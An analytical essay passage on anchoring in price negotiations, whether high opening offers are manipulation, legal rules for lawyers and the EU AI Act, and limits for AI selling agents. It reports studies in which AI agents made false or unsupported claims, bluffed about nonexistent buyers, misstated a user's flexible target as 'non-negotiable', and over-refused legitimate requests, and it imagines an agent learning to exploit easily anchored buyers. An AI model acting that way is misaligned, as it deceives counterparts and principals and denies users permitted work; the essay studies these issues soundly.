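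A selling agent can probably get higher prices from untrained people by opening with an ambitious but plausible offer. People make higher counteroffers when another person opens higher, and Shen and Jin's scenarios suggest that they stay even closer to an algorithm's offer. If the piano seller's agent opens at $1,100 and the buyer answers $600, the midpoint is still $850.

People may be less willing to meet software halfway, but the Osaka results suggest that this would protect them only a little. Participants offered the AI about 8% less than they offered people. If the piano buyer's concession shrank by the same proportion, he would move 46% of the way towards the agent's price instead of 50%, and pay about $830 instead of $850. This is a rough guide, because dividing a known number of points is different from haggling over a piano.

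An agent also has an advantage in patience. A person who opens at $1,100 may give in because she is tired or embarrassed, while software can repeat the price all afternoon. It can wait for the buyer to propose $850 and then suggest splitting the difference at $975. Liang and Xu's results suggest that patience matters a great deal between agents, but nobody in these experiments tested it against a person with other demands on their time.

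The evidence doesn't support a similar prediction for extreme openings. GPT-5.4's usual offer of 40 points out of 100 is close to what people offered each other, so its high acceptance rate is weak evidence of how people would respond to an opening of $1,400 for the piano. People split the difference less often when the first two offers are far apart, and closing a chat window is easier than walking out of a shop. But people might feel less insulted by software than by a person, in which case an agent could lose fewer deals by opening with an extreme offer. We can't tell which of these effects would be larger.

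A company with many customers could vary its agent's opening offers at random and keep whichever earned the most. It wouldn't need to know why that offer worked, and it would have little reason to publish the results. An agent could therefore learn to exploit people's tendency to split the difference before independent researchers had measured the effect.

A public experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could have an agent sell the same item at one of several randomly chosen opening prices. They could tell half the buyers that they were bargaining with a person, then explain the deception afterwards. Buyers would need to have real money at stake and be able to buy the item elsewhere, so that they could walk away. The researchers could then compare counteroffers, how often people split the difference, and the seller's average gain, including failed negotiations.

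The experiment would need more people than the one in Osaka. If one in five negotiations ended in impasse after a moderate opening and one in three after an extreme one, researchers would need about 170 buyers for each opening price for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing AI with human sellers at each price would take several times as many.

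## Whether using an anchor is manipulation or ordinary hard bargaining

Suppose the piano seller thinks her piano is worth about $800 and would take $600, but she asks for $1,400 because she has read that high opening offers bring higher counteroffers. Some people would call this manipulation and others hard bargaining. The label matters because most people think manipulation, unlike hard bargaining, needs an excuse.

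### The bluffing defence

The best-known defence of offers like hers comes from Albert Carr, who compared business to poker in a 1968 article for the *Harvard Business Review*. He argued that nobody thinks less of a poker player for bluffing, or expects the game to follow "the ethical principles preached in churches" (quoted in the University of Arkansas' *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). Carr thought that business, like a game, has its own ethics, and that these permit bluffing too.

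On this view, the $1,400 offer is harmless. Buyers know that sellers start high. The seller says nothing false, because her offer is a promise to sell at that price, and she would gladly keep it. The buyer can leave if he doesn't like the price.

The seller says nothing false by naming a number alone. But if she adds that she couldn't possibly take less than $1,200, she has lied about her reservation price. To defend herself, she then has to argue that buyers don't take such statements seriously.

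The Theology of Work Project points out that bluffing seems acceptable because we assume everyone knows the rules, but often they don't. Many people in the survey that Ayres and Siegelman cite, for example, thought a new car's sticker price was fixed. Poker players also choose to play, whereas someone who needs a car may not realise they are bargaining.

Knowing the rules also protects a poker player better than it protects a buyer. A player who suspects a bluff can call it, but a buyer who knows that $1,400 is inflated may still offer more because of it, since warnings about anchoring do little to reduce its effect.

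The buyer's freedom to leave shows that the seller hasn't coerced him, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, which usually leaves people free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

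Carr also argued from how businesses behave. According to College of Charleston's *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, he claimed that most business people accept practices that break ordinary moral rules, and that anyone who refuses to use them is at a serious disadvantage. Even if this were true, it wouldn't show that the practices are right. The disadvantage is also doubtful for extreme opening offers, since the MBA students who used them to trade computer chips closed fewer deals and earned no more in total than the others.

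Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, disputes the comparison to poker itself. One difference is that poker only moves money between the players, whereas the piano buyer and seller have a $400 surplus to share, which they lose if a bluff drives one of them away.

Carr's defence works best when both sides know they are bluffing and have chosen to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that trickery that would be wrong elsewhere may not be wrong at all in games and sport. But this excuses the $1,400 offer only if the buyer also knows that bluffing is involved and has chosen to take part.

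### What counts as manipulation

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently appeal to people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Whether the $1,400 offer qualifies depends on how it affects the buyer. He may raise his counteroffer because he infers from the offer that the seller has other buyers. In that case he has reflected, even if he is wrong. But if the number raises his estimate of the piano's value without his noticing, it has made little appeal to his judgement.

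In a real sale, both can happen at once, and "sufficiently" doesn't specify how much reflection is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for accounts that treat all non-rational influence as manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview makes a good impression without giving much evidence of what they're normally like, and few people would call that manipulation.

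*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decisions. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require false beliefs, so the seller can't defend herself just by saying she told no lies.

She could reply that nothing is hidden, because the buyer can see the price, but he may not notice how it affects him. Few of the Tucson estate agents mentioned the list price as a reason for their valuations, although it had influenced them. The case of a buyer who has read about anchoring is harder to judge, because he knows the price may influence him but can't tell how much it has.

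The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. In a 1996 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called it an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. For example, a belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if someone dwells too much on something that matters little to the choice.

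On this account, the piano seller manipulates the buyer if she wants him to believe that the piano is worth $1,400 when she thinks it is worth $800. She isn't manipulating him if she only wants room to make concessions and assumes that he knows this, though she could say the same words in both cases.

The three accounts can disagree about the same sale. Suppose the seller wants to mislead the buyer, but he laughs at her price and offers what he had already planned to offer. Noggle would still call her attempt manipulative, but Susser and colleagues would say she hasn't manipulated him, because she hasn't influenced him.

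Now suppose she honestly but wrongly believes that the piano is worth $1,400. Noggle would not call her offer manipulative, because she isn't trying to mislead anyone. Sunstein's definition doesn't mention intention, so her offer could still be manipulative if it raised the buyer's estimate without engaging his judgement.

Finally, suppose she tells the buyer that she is starting high because high numbers pull people's offers up. Her influence is no longer hidden, so it would be hard to call it manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account. But if anchoring works even on people who know about it, the number could still distort his judgement. This seems to be a weakness in their account, although a warning at least gives the buyer a chance to look up prices or leave.

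Defining manipulation as hidden influence also leaves out pressure. If the seller's AI agent repeats $1,400 all afternoon until the buyer is too tired to argue, the buyer knows what is happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging and peer pressure as examples of manipulation that is not hidden. In 2025, Noggle proposed that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which he treats as another sort of mistake. It is unclear whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

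### The same $1,400 offered to four buyers

The definitions are easier to compare when the price stays the same and the circumstances change.

In the first case, the buyer is a piano dealer who negotiates every week. He expects an inflated opening price, knows what similar pianos sell for and will probably make an equally unreasonable counteroffer. The opening price might still affect him, as list prices affected estate agents, but he has chosen a trade in which people bargain like this, and he does it himself. This is ordinary hard bargaining, and Carr's comparison with poker fits it well.

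In the second, the buyer has recently moved from a country where people pay the marked price. He takes $1,400 to be the price, although the seller has said the same thing to him as to a buyer who haggles. If he has no alternative and would pay up to $1,500, he may pay the $1,400, while the buyer who haggles pays $1,000.

Her responsibility depends on what she knows. If she has no reason to suspect that he doesn't haggle, she has made an ordinary offer to someone who misunderstood it. If he asks whether $1,400 is the price and she says yes, knowing what he thinks, she is using his ignorance to get $400 more. She could avoid the problem by writing "or best offer" in the advertisement, and she would lose little by doing so because buyers who know the convention already expect to haggle.

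In the third, a company's AI agent sells the piano and predicts how strongly each buyer will respond to an anchor. Two buyers would each pay up to $1,200. The table gives invented figures for what the agent expects, assuming that the buyers split the difference if they agree and that the piano otherwise goes to the dealer for $600.

| Buyer | Opening price | Counteroffer | Final price | Chance of a deal | Expected gain |
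| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easily anchored | $1,000 | $600 | $800 | 80% | $160 |
| Easily anchored | $1,400 | $800 | $1,100 | 35% | $175 |
| Hardly anchored | $1,000 | $600 | $800 | 80% | $160 |
| Hardly anchored | $1,400 | $600 | $1,000 | 35% | $140 |

The agent earns more on average by asking the easily anchored buyer for $1,400 and the other buyer for $1,000. If both agree, the easily anchored buyer pays $300 more, although the piano is worth the same to both. Unlike an ordinary personalised price, which depends on what a buyer is willing to pay, the agent's price depends on how badly the opening figure distorts the buyer's judgement.

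*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits people's decision-making vulnerabilities. Using a model to predict how easily each person can be anchored, and secretly targeting them accordingly, fits this definition almost exactly. It is uncertain whether a company could make these predictions well enough, but de Haan and Linde's results suggest that some people are consistently easier to anchor than others, which is a pattern a model could learn.

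The company might not intend any of this. An agent that learns by trial and error could start asking for more from easily anchored people even if nobody had thought about anchoring. Noggle's 1996 account is hard to apply here because nobody is trying to cause a mistake. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, says that people manipulate when they use a method without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the person they influence, which describes the company rather well.

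In the fourth case, the seller backs up her price by saying that a dealer offered her $1,300 yesterday, when he actually offered $600. The buyer now has false evidence about her alternatives, and reasoning carefully about it will lead him to offer more. Knowing that sellers inflate their opening prices doesn't help him much, because that convention doesn't extend to inventing other people's offers.

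The four cases differ in these ways:

| Buyer | Knows that opening prices are inflated | What the seller intends | Seller targets his weakness | Seller says something false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dealer | Yes | To leave room to bargain | No | No |
| Newcomer | No | To leave room to bargain, or to profit from his mistake | Only if she knows he is unaware | No |
| Easily anchored buyer | Probably | To earn as much as possible from each buyer | Yes | No |
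| Buyer who hears an invented reason | Probably | To make him believe something false | No | Yes |

We therefore can't tell from the $1,400 price alone whether the seller has manipulated anyone. The invented offer is the clearest wrong because it is a lie. Targeting the easily anchored buyer is the next clearest, and it is hard to defend as part of a game, since he doesn't know that the agent chose the price because of his weakness. The newcomer's case depends mostly on whether the seller realises the newcomer is confused.

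Some philosophers doubt that a sharp line separates manipulation from other kinds of influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that influences are more or less manipulative depending on features such as how hidden they are, whether they exploit vulnerabilities and how far they depart from what people expect. This seems right for bargaining. A seller who asks $950 in the hope of getting $850 also uses the effect of a high first number, but mildly and in a way that most buyers expect.

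### If every first number is an anchor

The seller could reply that she can't avoid influencing the buyer. If she asked for $800, that would be an anchor too, and it might pull his offer below what he would have paid. She could argue that since some number has to come first, she may choose the one that suits her.

People have made the same argument for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man riding a crowded train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

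Any opening price will have some effect on the buyer's judgement, but that doesn't excuse a piano seller for picking the one that distorts it most. She could base her price on something else, such as what similar pianos have sold for plus a margin for haggling. She could also ask the buyer to make the first offer, though this is harder for a shop that puts a price tag on everything.

The seller can't have a duty to avoid anchoring altogether, because no opening price is neutral. Even the average of recent sales favours one side when the piano is better or worse than average. A weaker, reasonable duty would be to be able to give an honest reason for her price that doesn't depend on the buyer misjudging the piano.

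An opening of $950 passes this test if the seller's reason is "I'd like $850 and I expect you to haggle". An opening of $1,400 might pass for the same reason if she were selling to the dealer and expected him to start at $200. It fails if she picks $1,400 because this particular buyer will be slow to realise that it is too much.

### What lawyers may say about a price

The law mostly deals with false statements and rarely with anchors. In the abstract of *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, partly reprinted by the Living Library, Sunstein explains that manipulation takes so many forms that it is very hard to regulate as such in a society that values free markets and free speech. He thinks the case for a legal response is stronger when manipulators are more self-interested and better at bypassing deliberation.

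Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt, bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. But an official comment, which appears in Kansas 16th Judicial District's *Rule 4.1*, says that people in negotiations don't ordinarily treat some statements as statements of material fact, such as estimates of price or value and what a party would accept to settle a claim. Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, says the rule permits "a degree of guile".

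A lawyer selling the piano for a client could therefore ask for $1,400 and say it was worth that much. He could probably also say that his client wouldn't take less than $1,200, even if he knew she would take $600. The rule allows some statements that are manipulative on Noggle's account, because the lawyer wants the buyer to believe something false.

He couldn't invent the dealer's $1,300 offer. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* says that a specific, verifiable false claim goes beyond permissible posturing, and gives a misstated cost as an example. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) describes a similar case from an ethics opinion, in which a lawyer misstates a cost that he knows will be only $20 per employee.

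The rule does little to protect a newcomer who doesn't know that people haggle. Lawyers generally have no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, and the comment relies on "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* objects that the comment doesn't specify what these conventions are, or whether it matters if everyone in the negotiation follows the same ones. Carr's argument has the same gap, which matters more when a lawyer negotiates with an untrained person than with another lawyer.

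Not every state uses the same wording. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* leaves out the word "material" and forbids any knowingly false statement of fact or law. This looks stricter, but a lawyer there could still argue that a statement about what his client would accept is posturing rather than a statement of fact.

These rules bind lawyers and not piano sellers, but they are a useful record of what a profession with much experience of negotiating decided to tolerate. Lawyers may bluff about value and intentions, but not about checkable facts.

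### Consumer law and the EU AI Act

European consumer law goes further, because it also considers how a business affects a customer's decision. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to buy things they otherwise wouldn't. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, authorities don't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to affect an average consumer. A business can break the law even by presenting accurate information, if it does so misleadingly.

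The directive covers businesses that deal with consumers, so it wouldn't apply to a private individual selling her own piano. A piano shop that invented a rival offer would clearly risk breaking it. An inflated asking price alone would be harder to challenge, because the legal standard is an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and who probably knows that shops haggle over used pianos. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that this definition doesn't exclude the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions, so a lawyer could at least raise anchoring.

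Article 5 of the EU's AI Act deals with manipulation directly. It bans AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- They use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People consequently make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
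- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An agent that picks its opening price to exploit anchoring could well meet the ban's condition about techniques. The European Commission says that manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, and that the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, for instance if the system learned it in training. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so an agent wouldn't necessarily escape it by announcing that its opening price was an anchor.

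The closest example in the European Commission's guidelines is a system that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, and contrasts it with a system that openly analyses emotions to improve customer service. An agent that makes higher demands of people who are easily anchored does something very similar, but exploits a different weakness.

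It would probably still be legal under Article 5, because overpaying $300 for a piano is unlikely to count as significant harm. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the Commission says the effect on each individual must be material and significant. An agent that used anchoring to take an extra €50 from each of 100,000 customers would gain €5 million for its company, and the ban might not apply to any of those sales.

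The threshold makes more sense for larger transactions. An agent that used the same technique to sell someone a ruinously expensive loan, or add €20,000 to the price of a flat, could plausibly cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the overall threshold as high and some of the criteria as highly subjective. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

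A separate ban in Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Being easy to anchor isn't on that list. An agent that exploited an older buyer's cognitive decline could fall under this ban, but only if the harm was significant. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover targeting based on details such as someone's phone model, which may hint at their income but doesn't place them in a vulnerable group.

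For small overpayments, other laws may offer better protection. The Future of Privacy Forum says that Europe's data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, which rules out uses that are unexpected, misleading or unjustifiably harmful to the person. If an agent quoted a customer $1,400 because of how he had haggled in the past, he could argue that he never expected the company to use his data that way. Some American bans on personalised pricing might also cover this offer, since it depends on personal data.

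## What limits an AI agent could observe in its opening offers

Suppose the piano seller hands the sale to an AI agent and tells it to get as much as it can. The agent works for her, so it shouldn't reveal that she would take $600. But the buyer's interests matter too, and he may pay hundreds of dollars more because of a misleading number. If she owes him some honesty when she bargains herself, it isn't obvious why she would owe him less when an agent bargains for her.

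*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns five duties from American agency law into tests for AI negotiators. An agent must be loyal to its principal, stay within its authority, keep her confidences, work diligently for her and make no false claims on her behalf. Only the duty not to make false claims gives the buyer much protection, and an opening of $1,400 doesn't break it. Asking for less out of sympathy would come closer to breaking a duty, because the agent might be disloyal to its principal.

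### What published rules for AI models cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a default rule that "the assistant should not mislead the user, developer, or third parties". An agent selling the piano therefore shouldn't invent a rival offer. A user or developer can override the rule with an explicit instruction, but doing so may violate OpenAI's separate usage policies.

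The buyer's protection also depends on whether he is the agent's user. If he talks to a shop's chatbot, he counts as its user, and the rule also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change his understanding, which might include the fact that the price is negotiable. If the seller's personal AI assistant emails him, he is a third party, and the wording on withheld information refers only to the user's understanding.

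OpenAI also tells its models not to reveal private information. If the buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would take, the agent should refuse to answer rather than lie. The agent may lie only as a last resort, to protect something its instructions explicitly mark as confidential.

These rules don't specify what an agent may ask for a piano. In one example, a car-selling bot should refuse when a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for $1. Refusing protects the seller, not the buyer, from an absurd price. A fairness rule forbids discrimination by demographic traits when a model helps someone make a decision, but being easy to anchor isn't a demographic trait. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. That promise might cover an agent that seeks out easily anchored buyers, but it doesn't mention prices.

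OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and list no changes on third parties or prices.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also ranks the parties that Claude serves. According to a critical commentary published by Lawfare, Anthropic keeps ultimate authority in this hierarchy of "principals", and the implications for developers and users are not spelled out in much detail. The ranking can determine whose instructions Claude follows, but it doesn't determine what Claude may ask of a buyer who is not one of the principals.

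### Five policies for selling the piano

Suppose the easily anchored buyer in the earlier example is a novice and the other buyer is experienced. Each would pay up to $1,200. The novice counters an opening offer of $1,000 with $600 and one of $1,400 with $800, while the experienced buyer counters either with $600. As before, the chance of a deal is 80% after the lower opening and 35% after the higher one, and any deal splits the difference between the two offers.

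| Policy | Opening and final price, novice | Opening and final price, experienced buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open as high as pays | $1,400, then $1,100 | $1,000, then $800 |
| Open only at a figure with true reasons behind it | $1,000, then $800 | $1,000, then $800 |
| Open ambitiously but say the price is negotiable | $1,400, then $1,060 | $1,400, then $970 |
| Open lower for buyers who seem untrained | $1,000, then $800 | $1,400, then $1,000 |
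| Never predict who is easily anchored | $1,000, then $800 | $1,000, then $800 |

The figures are invented, except for one based loosely on eBay data. The prices for the "negotiable" policy assume that buyers offer 10% less when they know the seller is flexible, because eBay buyers offered about that much less for items with round prices, which signal flexibility.

The agent can give true reasons for opening at $1,000. Three similar pianos sold for an average of $810, and the seller hopes for about $800 and has left room for haggling.

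If half the buyers are novices, the seller earns an average of $167.50 per buyer with the most profitable high opening, compared with $160 when she gives only true reasons. The difference is small because the high opening loses so many sales. It would be larger with a buyer who can't leave, such as the man who needed a piano for a concert the next day. A limit on opening offers therefore costs the seller more with the buyers who most need its protection.

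A rule requiring an agent to give true reasons for its opening offer would be too easy to satisfy. The agent could find one sale at $1,300 among twenty recent sales and mention only that one. The rule would also have to require the agent to represent the evidence fairly, for example by citing the average sale price, and to give the reason it actually used to set its price.

### Loyalty to the seller

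The seller could object that an agent with such limits isn't fully on her side, since she wants the best price and asking for $1,400 is legal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of an agent's job. It defines loyalty as keeping outsiders from inferring the principal's private information and resisting their attempts at manipulation, and neither requirement limits what the agent may do to the outsiders.

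Loyalty to a client doesn't usually require doing everything that would profit her. A lawyer who refuses to invent a rival offer isn't disloyal, because his profession's rules forbid such lies and his client can know this when she hires him. An AI agent can also refuse without being disloyal if the seller learns its limits in advance. She can then name the opening price herself or use another agent.

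An agent that accepted a user's instruction to ask for $1,400 but secretly asked for $1,000 would be deceiving that user. OpenAI lets its models object to an instruction but tells them not to enforce morality on their own initiative.

A seller may lose little by giving up dishonest tactics. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight models and seven games, including the sale of a car and a bicycle. Agents that could consult a simulated user made inaccurate or unsupported statements to the other side, or raised terms outside the negotiation, in 5.5% of cases, compared with 2.6% for agents without a user. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers when there were none.

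Such behaviour barely correlated with what the agents earned. But most cases were mistakes about the state of the negotiation rather than calculated lies, and the other side was always an AI agent, so a well-chosen lie might still work on a person buying a piano.

A narrower objection is that saying the price is negotiable can reveal the principal's flexibility. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) counts it as a failure when an agent hints that its principal is motivated, rushed or flexible. In the paper's example, a car seller tells her agent not to reveal that she is motivated, but the agent tells the buyer anyway. If the piano seller agrees to advertise "$1,400 or best offer", however, the agent reveals nothing the seller wanted kept private.

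The agent should still keep its principal's limit secret. Liu tested a simple rule-based agent that averaged 70% of the best achievable gain. When the agent added one sentence stating the limit, the gain fell to zero because the simulated counterpart offered exactly that amount. Real agents often reveal the limit. Across 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the share of negotiations in which this happened ranged from 2% to 80%. Liu ran these models with little or no extended reasoning, so stronger setups may do better.

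Advertising flexibility could even earn the seller more, since round-priced items on eBay sold more often despite drawing lower offers. If the word "negotiable" raised the chance of selling to the novice from 35% to 42%, the seller's average gain from him would rise from $175 to $193. Without that word, a buyer might take $1,400 for a fixed price and leave without making an offer. This policy protects him less well against anchoring, because he still hears $1,400.

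### Competition from less scrupulous agents

If one developer's agent gets $800 from novices and another's gets $1,100, some sellers will choose the second. Pan and colleagues found that agents with more extreme openings tended to earn more, with a typical correlation of 0.39. The researchers didn't assign the openings, so other differences in how the agents bargained may explain part of the correlation.

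A restrained agent could also do badly within a single sale. If the buyer's agent answers an honest opening offer of $1,000 with $200, the midpoint is $600 and the seller gains nothing. But a limit on the opening price doesn't require her agent to meet halfway. It can cite the three recent sales, come down to $900 and stay there. True reasons are useful here because the buyer's agent can check them.

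Restraint is harder to sustain when buyers don't check, because each seller who adopts it loses money while buyers benefit. Qian and colleagues warn that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents could also weaken people's own norms of fairness, which would make bargaining worse for everyone. They didn't test this, but if they are right, competition is a reason to bind all agents to the same limit rather than to have none.

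### Buyers who seem untrained

Opening lower for untrained buyers would help the people most at risk, but it is probably the hardest of the five policies to carry out. The agent would have to judge a buyer's experience from a few messages. If it identified four in five novices correctly, the fifth would still hear $1,400. Awkward wording may reflect a buyer's first language rather than inexperience, so the agent could treat ethnic groups differently. Experience is also an imperfect guide to who needs protection, since list prices influence estate agents too.

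Buyers would have a reason to pretend to be inexperienced. A dealer who wrote that he had never bought a piano would save $200. Agents may be easy to fool this way, since *Loyal Agents* reports that GPT-5.5 changed its financial advice in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency.

The agent could instead tell the buyer that the price is negotiable and what similar pianos have sold for. A novice would learn a lot from this, but it wouldn't help a dealer posing as a novice, who already knows it.

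Some buyers may find this policy paternalistic, because they don't want software to decide from their spelling that they need help. But a lower opening price takes no choices away from them. The objection is stronger against an agent that starts advising them on what to offer, because it would then be working for both sides.

### Predictions of susceptibility

Making less extreme opening offers to novices also conflicts with a ban on predicting who is easily anchored. A company that builds a model to identify and protect vulnerable buyers could use it to exploit them. The company can avoid this by giving every buyer the information a novice would need.

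A ban on these predictions would be narrow. The agent could still ask everyone for $1,400, which in the piano example would earn it more if over 57% of buyers were easily anchored. It could also estimate what each buyer was willing to pay.

In practice, a buyer's willingness to pay is hard to separate from their susceptibility to anchoring. A model trained on past sales learns which buyers paid more, but not whether they valued the item more or misjudged its value. A company could at least withhold from the model the data that most directly reveals susceptibility, such as how much each buyer's past counteroffers rose with the opening price.

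### Who could set the limit

A model's developer can influence more negotiations than anyone else. OpenAI, for example, could make its default against misleading third parties a rule that nobody can override. It reserves that level for rules it thinks the whole range of its customers needs, so a ban on lying in negotiations seems more likely to qualify than a rule about prices.

Strict rules can also make an agent useless to its principal. When Li and Shi tested 13 models, three failed more than half the time, almost entirely because they refused legitimate requests. An agent that treats all haggling as manipulation would have the same problem.

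A developer's rule may also fail to cover decisions a company makes outside the model. Separate software could predict that a buyer is easily anchored, then send the agent only an instruction to open at $1,400. The company that deploys the agent is better placed to prevent this because it controls the data and the pricing software, although it also profits from the practice.

An online marketplace could apply the same rule on opening offers to all its sellers, so that none would be at a disadvantage for showing restraint. It could also show recent sale prices next to each listing, mark which prices are negotiable and keep records of opening offers. However, a marketplace that earns a commission would also benefit from higher prices.

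Legislators can bind all of these companies, including those that run open-weight models and can remove a developer's safeguards. A law against unreasonable opening offers would be very hard to apply, because people disagree about what an item such as a used piano is worth. Laws against giving false reasons for an offer, or against predicting how susceptible a person is to anchoring, would be more practical because an inspector could look for evidence in a company's records.

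### Testing an agent's openings

Someone would have to check that agents follow whatever limits apply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In one of Pan and colleagues' negotiations, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Agents presented flexible preferences as fixed in 17% of negotiations with a user and 3% of those without one.

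Pan and colleagues measured how extreme an opening offer was by the share of the bargaining zone it claimed. By that measure, asking the original piano buyer for $1,400 claims 200% of the zone. The researchers compared otherwise identical negotiations with and without a user. A tester could use the same design but vary the counterpart instead.

As in the audit studies of car dealers, the tester would send the agent pairs of buyers with the same price limit and the same knowledge of prices, but one buyer in each pair would write like a novice. Simulated buyers make large samples practical. If opening prices have a standard deviation of $100, about 250 conversations with each kind of buyer would give an 80% chance of detecting a $25 difference in the average opening price.

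Liu shows how to keep such comparisons fair. The benchmark runs each of 252 situations in seven versions that differ only in the counterpart's tactics, and a program checks that the agent's initial instructions are identical. But the benchmark wouldn't detect an agent that opens too high. The simulated counterpart concedes by a formula and walks away only if the agent is still making hopeless proposals from the fifth turn onwards, so an extreme first offer can't anchor it or make it walk away. Liu has also released a method for detecting false claims made to the counterpart, but hasn't yet reported any results from it.

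A tester can check whether a stated reason set the price by changing the facts and running the negotiation again. Suppose the agent justifies asking $1,000 by citing sales that averaged $810. If it still asks for $1,000 when the average is $610, but gives a different justification, the sales probably didn't set its price.

Testing whether the company's system predicts a buyer's susceptibility to anchoring would require the whole system, including its customer records. The tester could create two sets of accounts with the same purchases and searches, but with past counteroffers that rose with the opening price in only one set. If that set then received higher opening offers for the same piano, the system would be responding to susceptibility.

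The tester should compare final prices as well as opening offers, as with the car dealers. Someone should also read the messages, since the inaccurate statements that Pan and colleagues found had almost no visible effect on earnings. The tests should include a principal who can talk to the agent. Problem behaviour towards the other side rose from 2.6% of negotiations to about 4% even when the simulated user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you".
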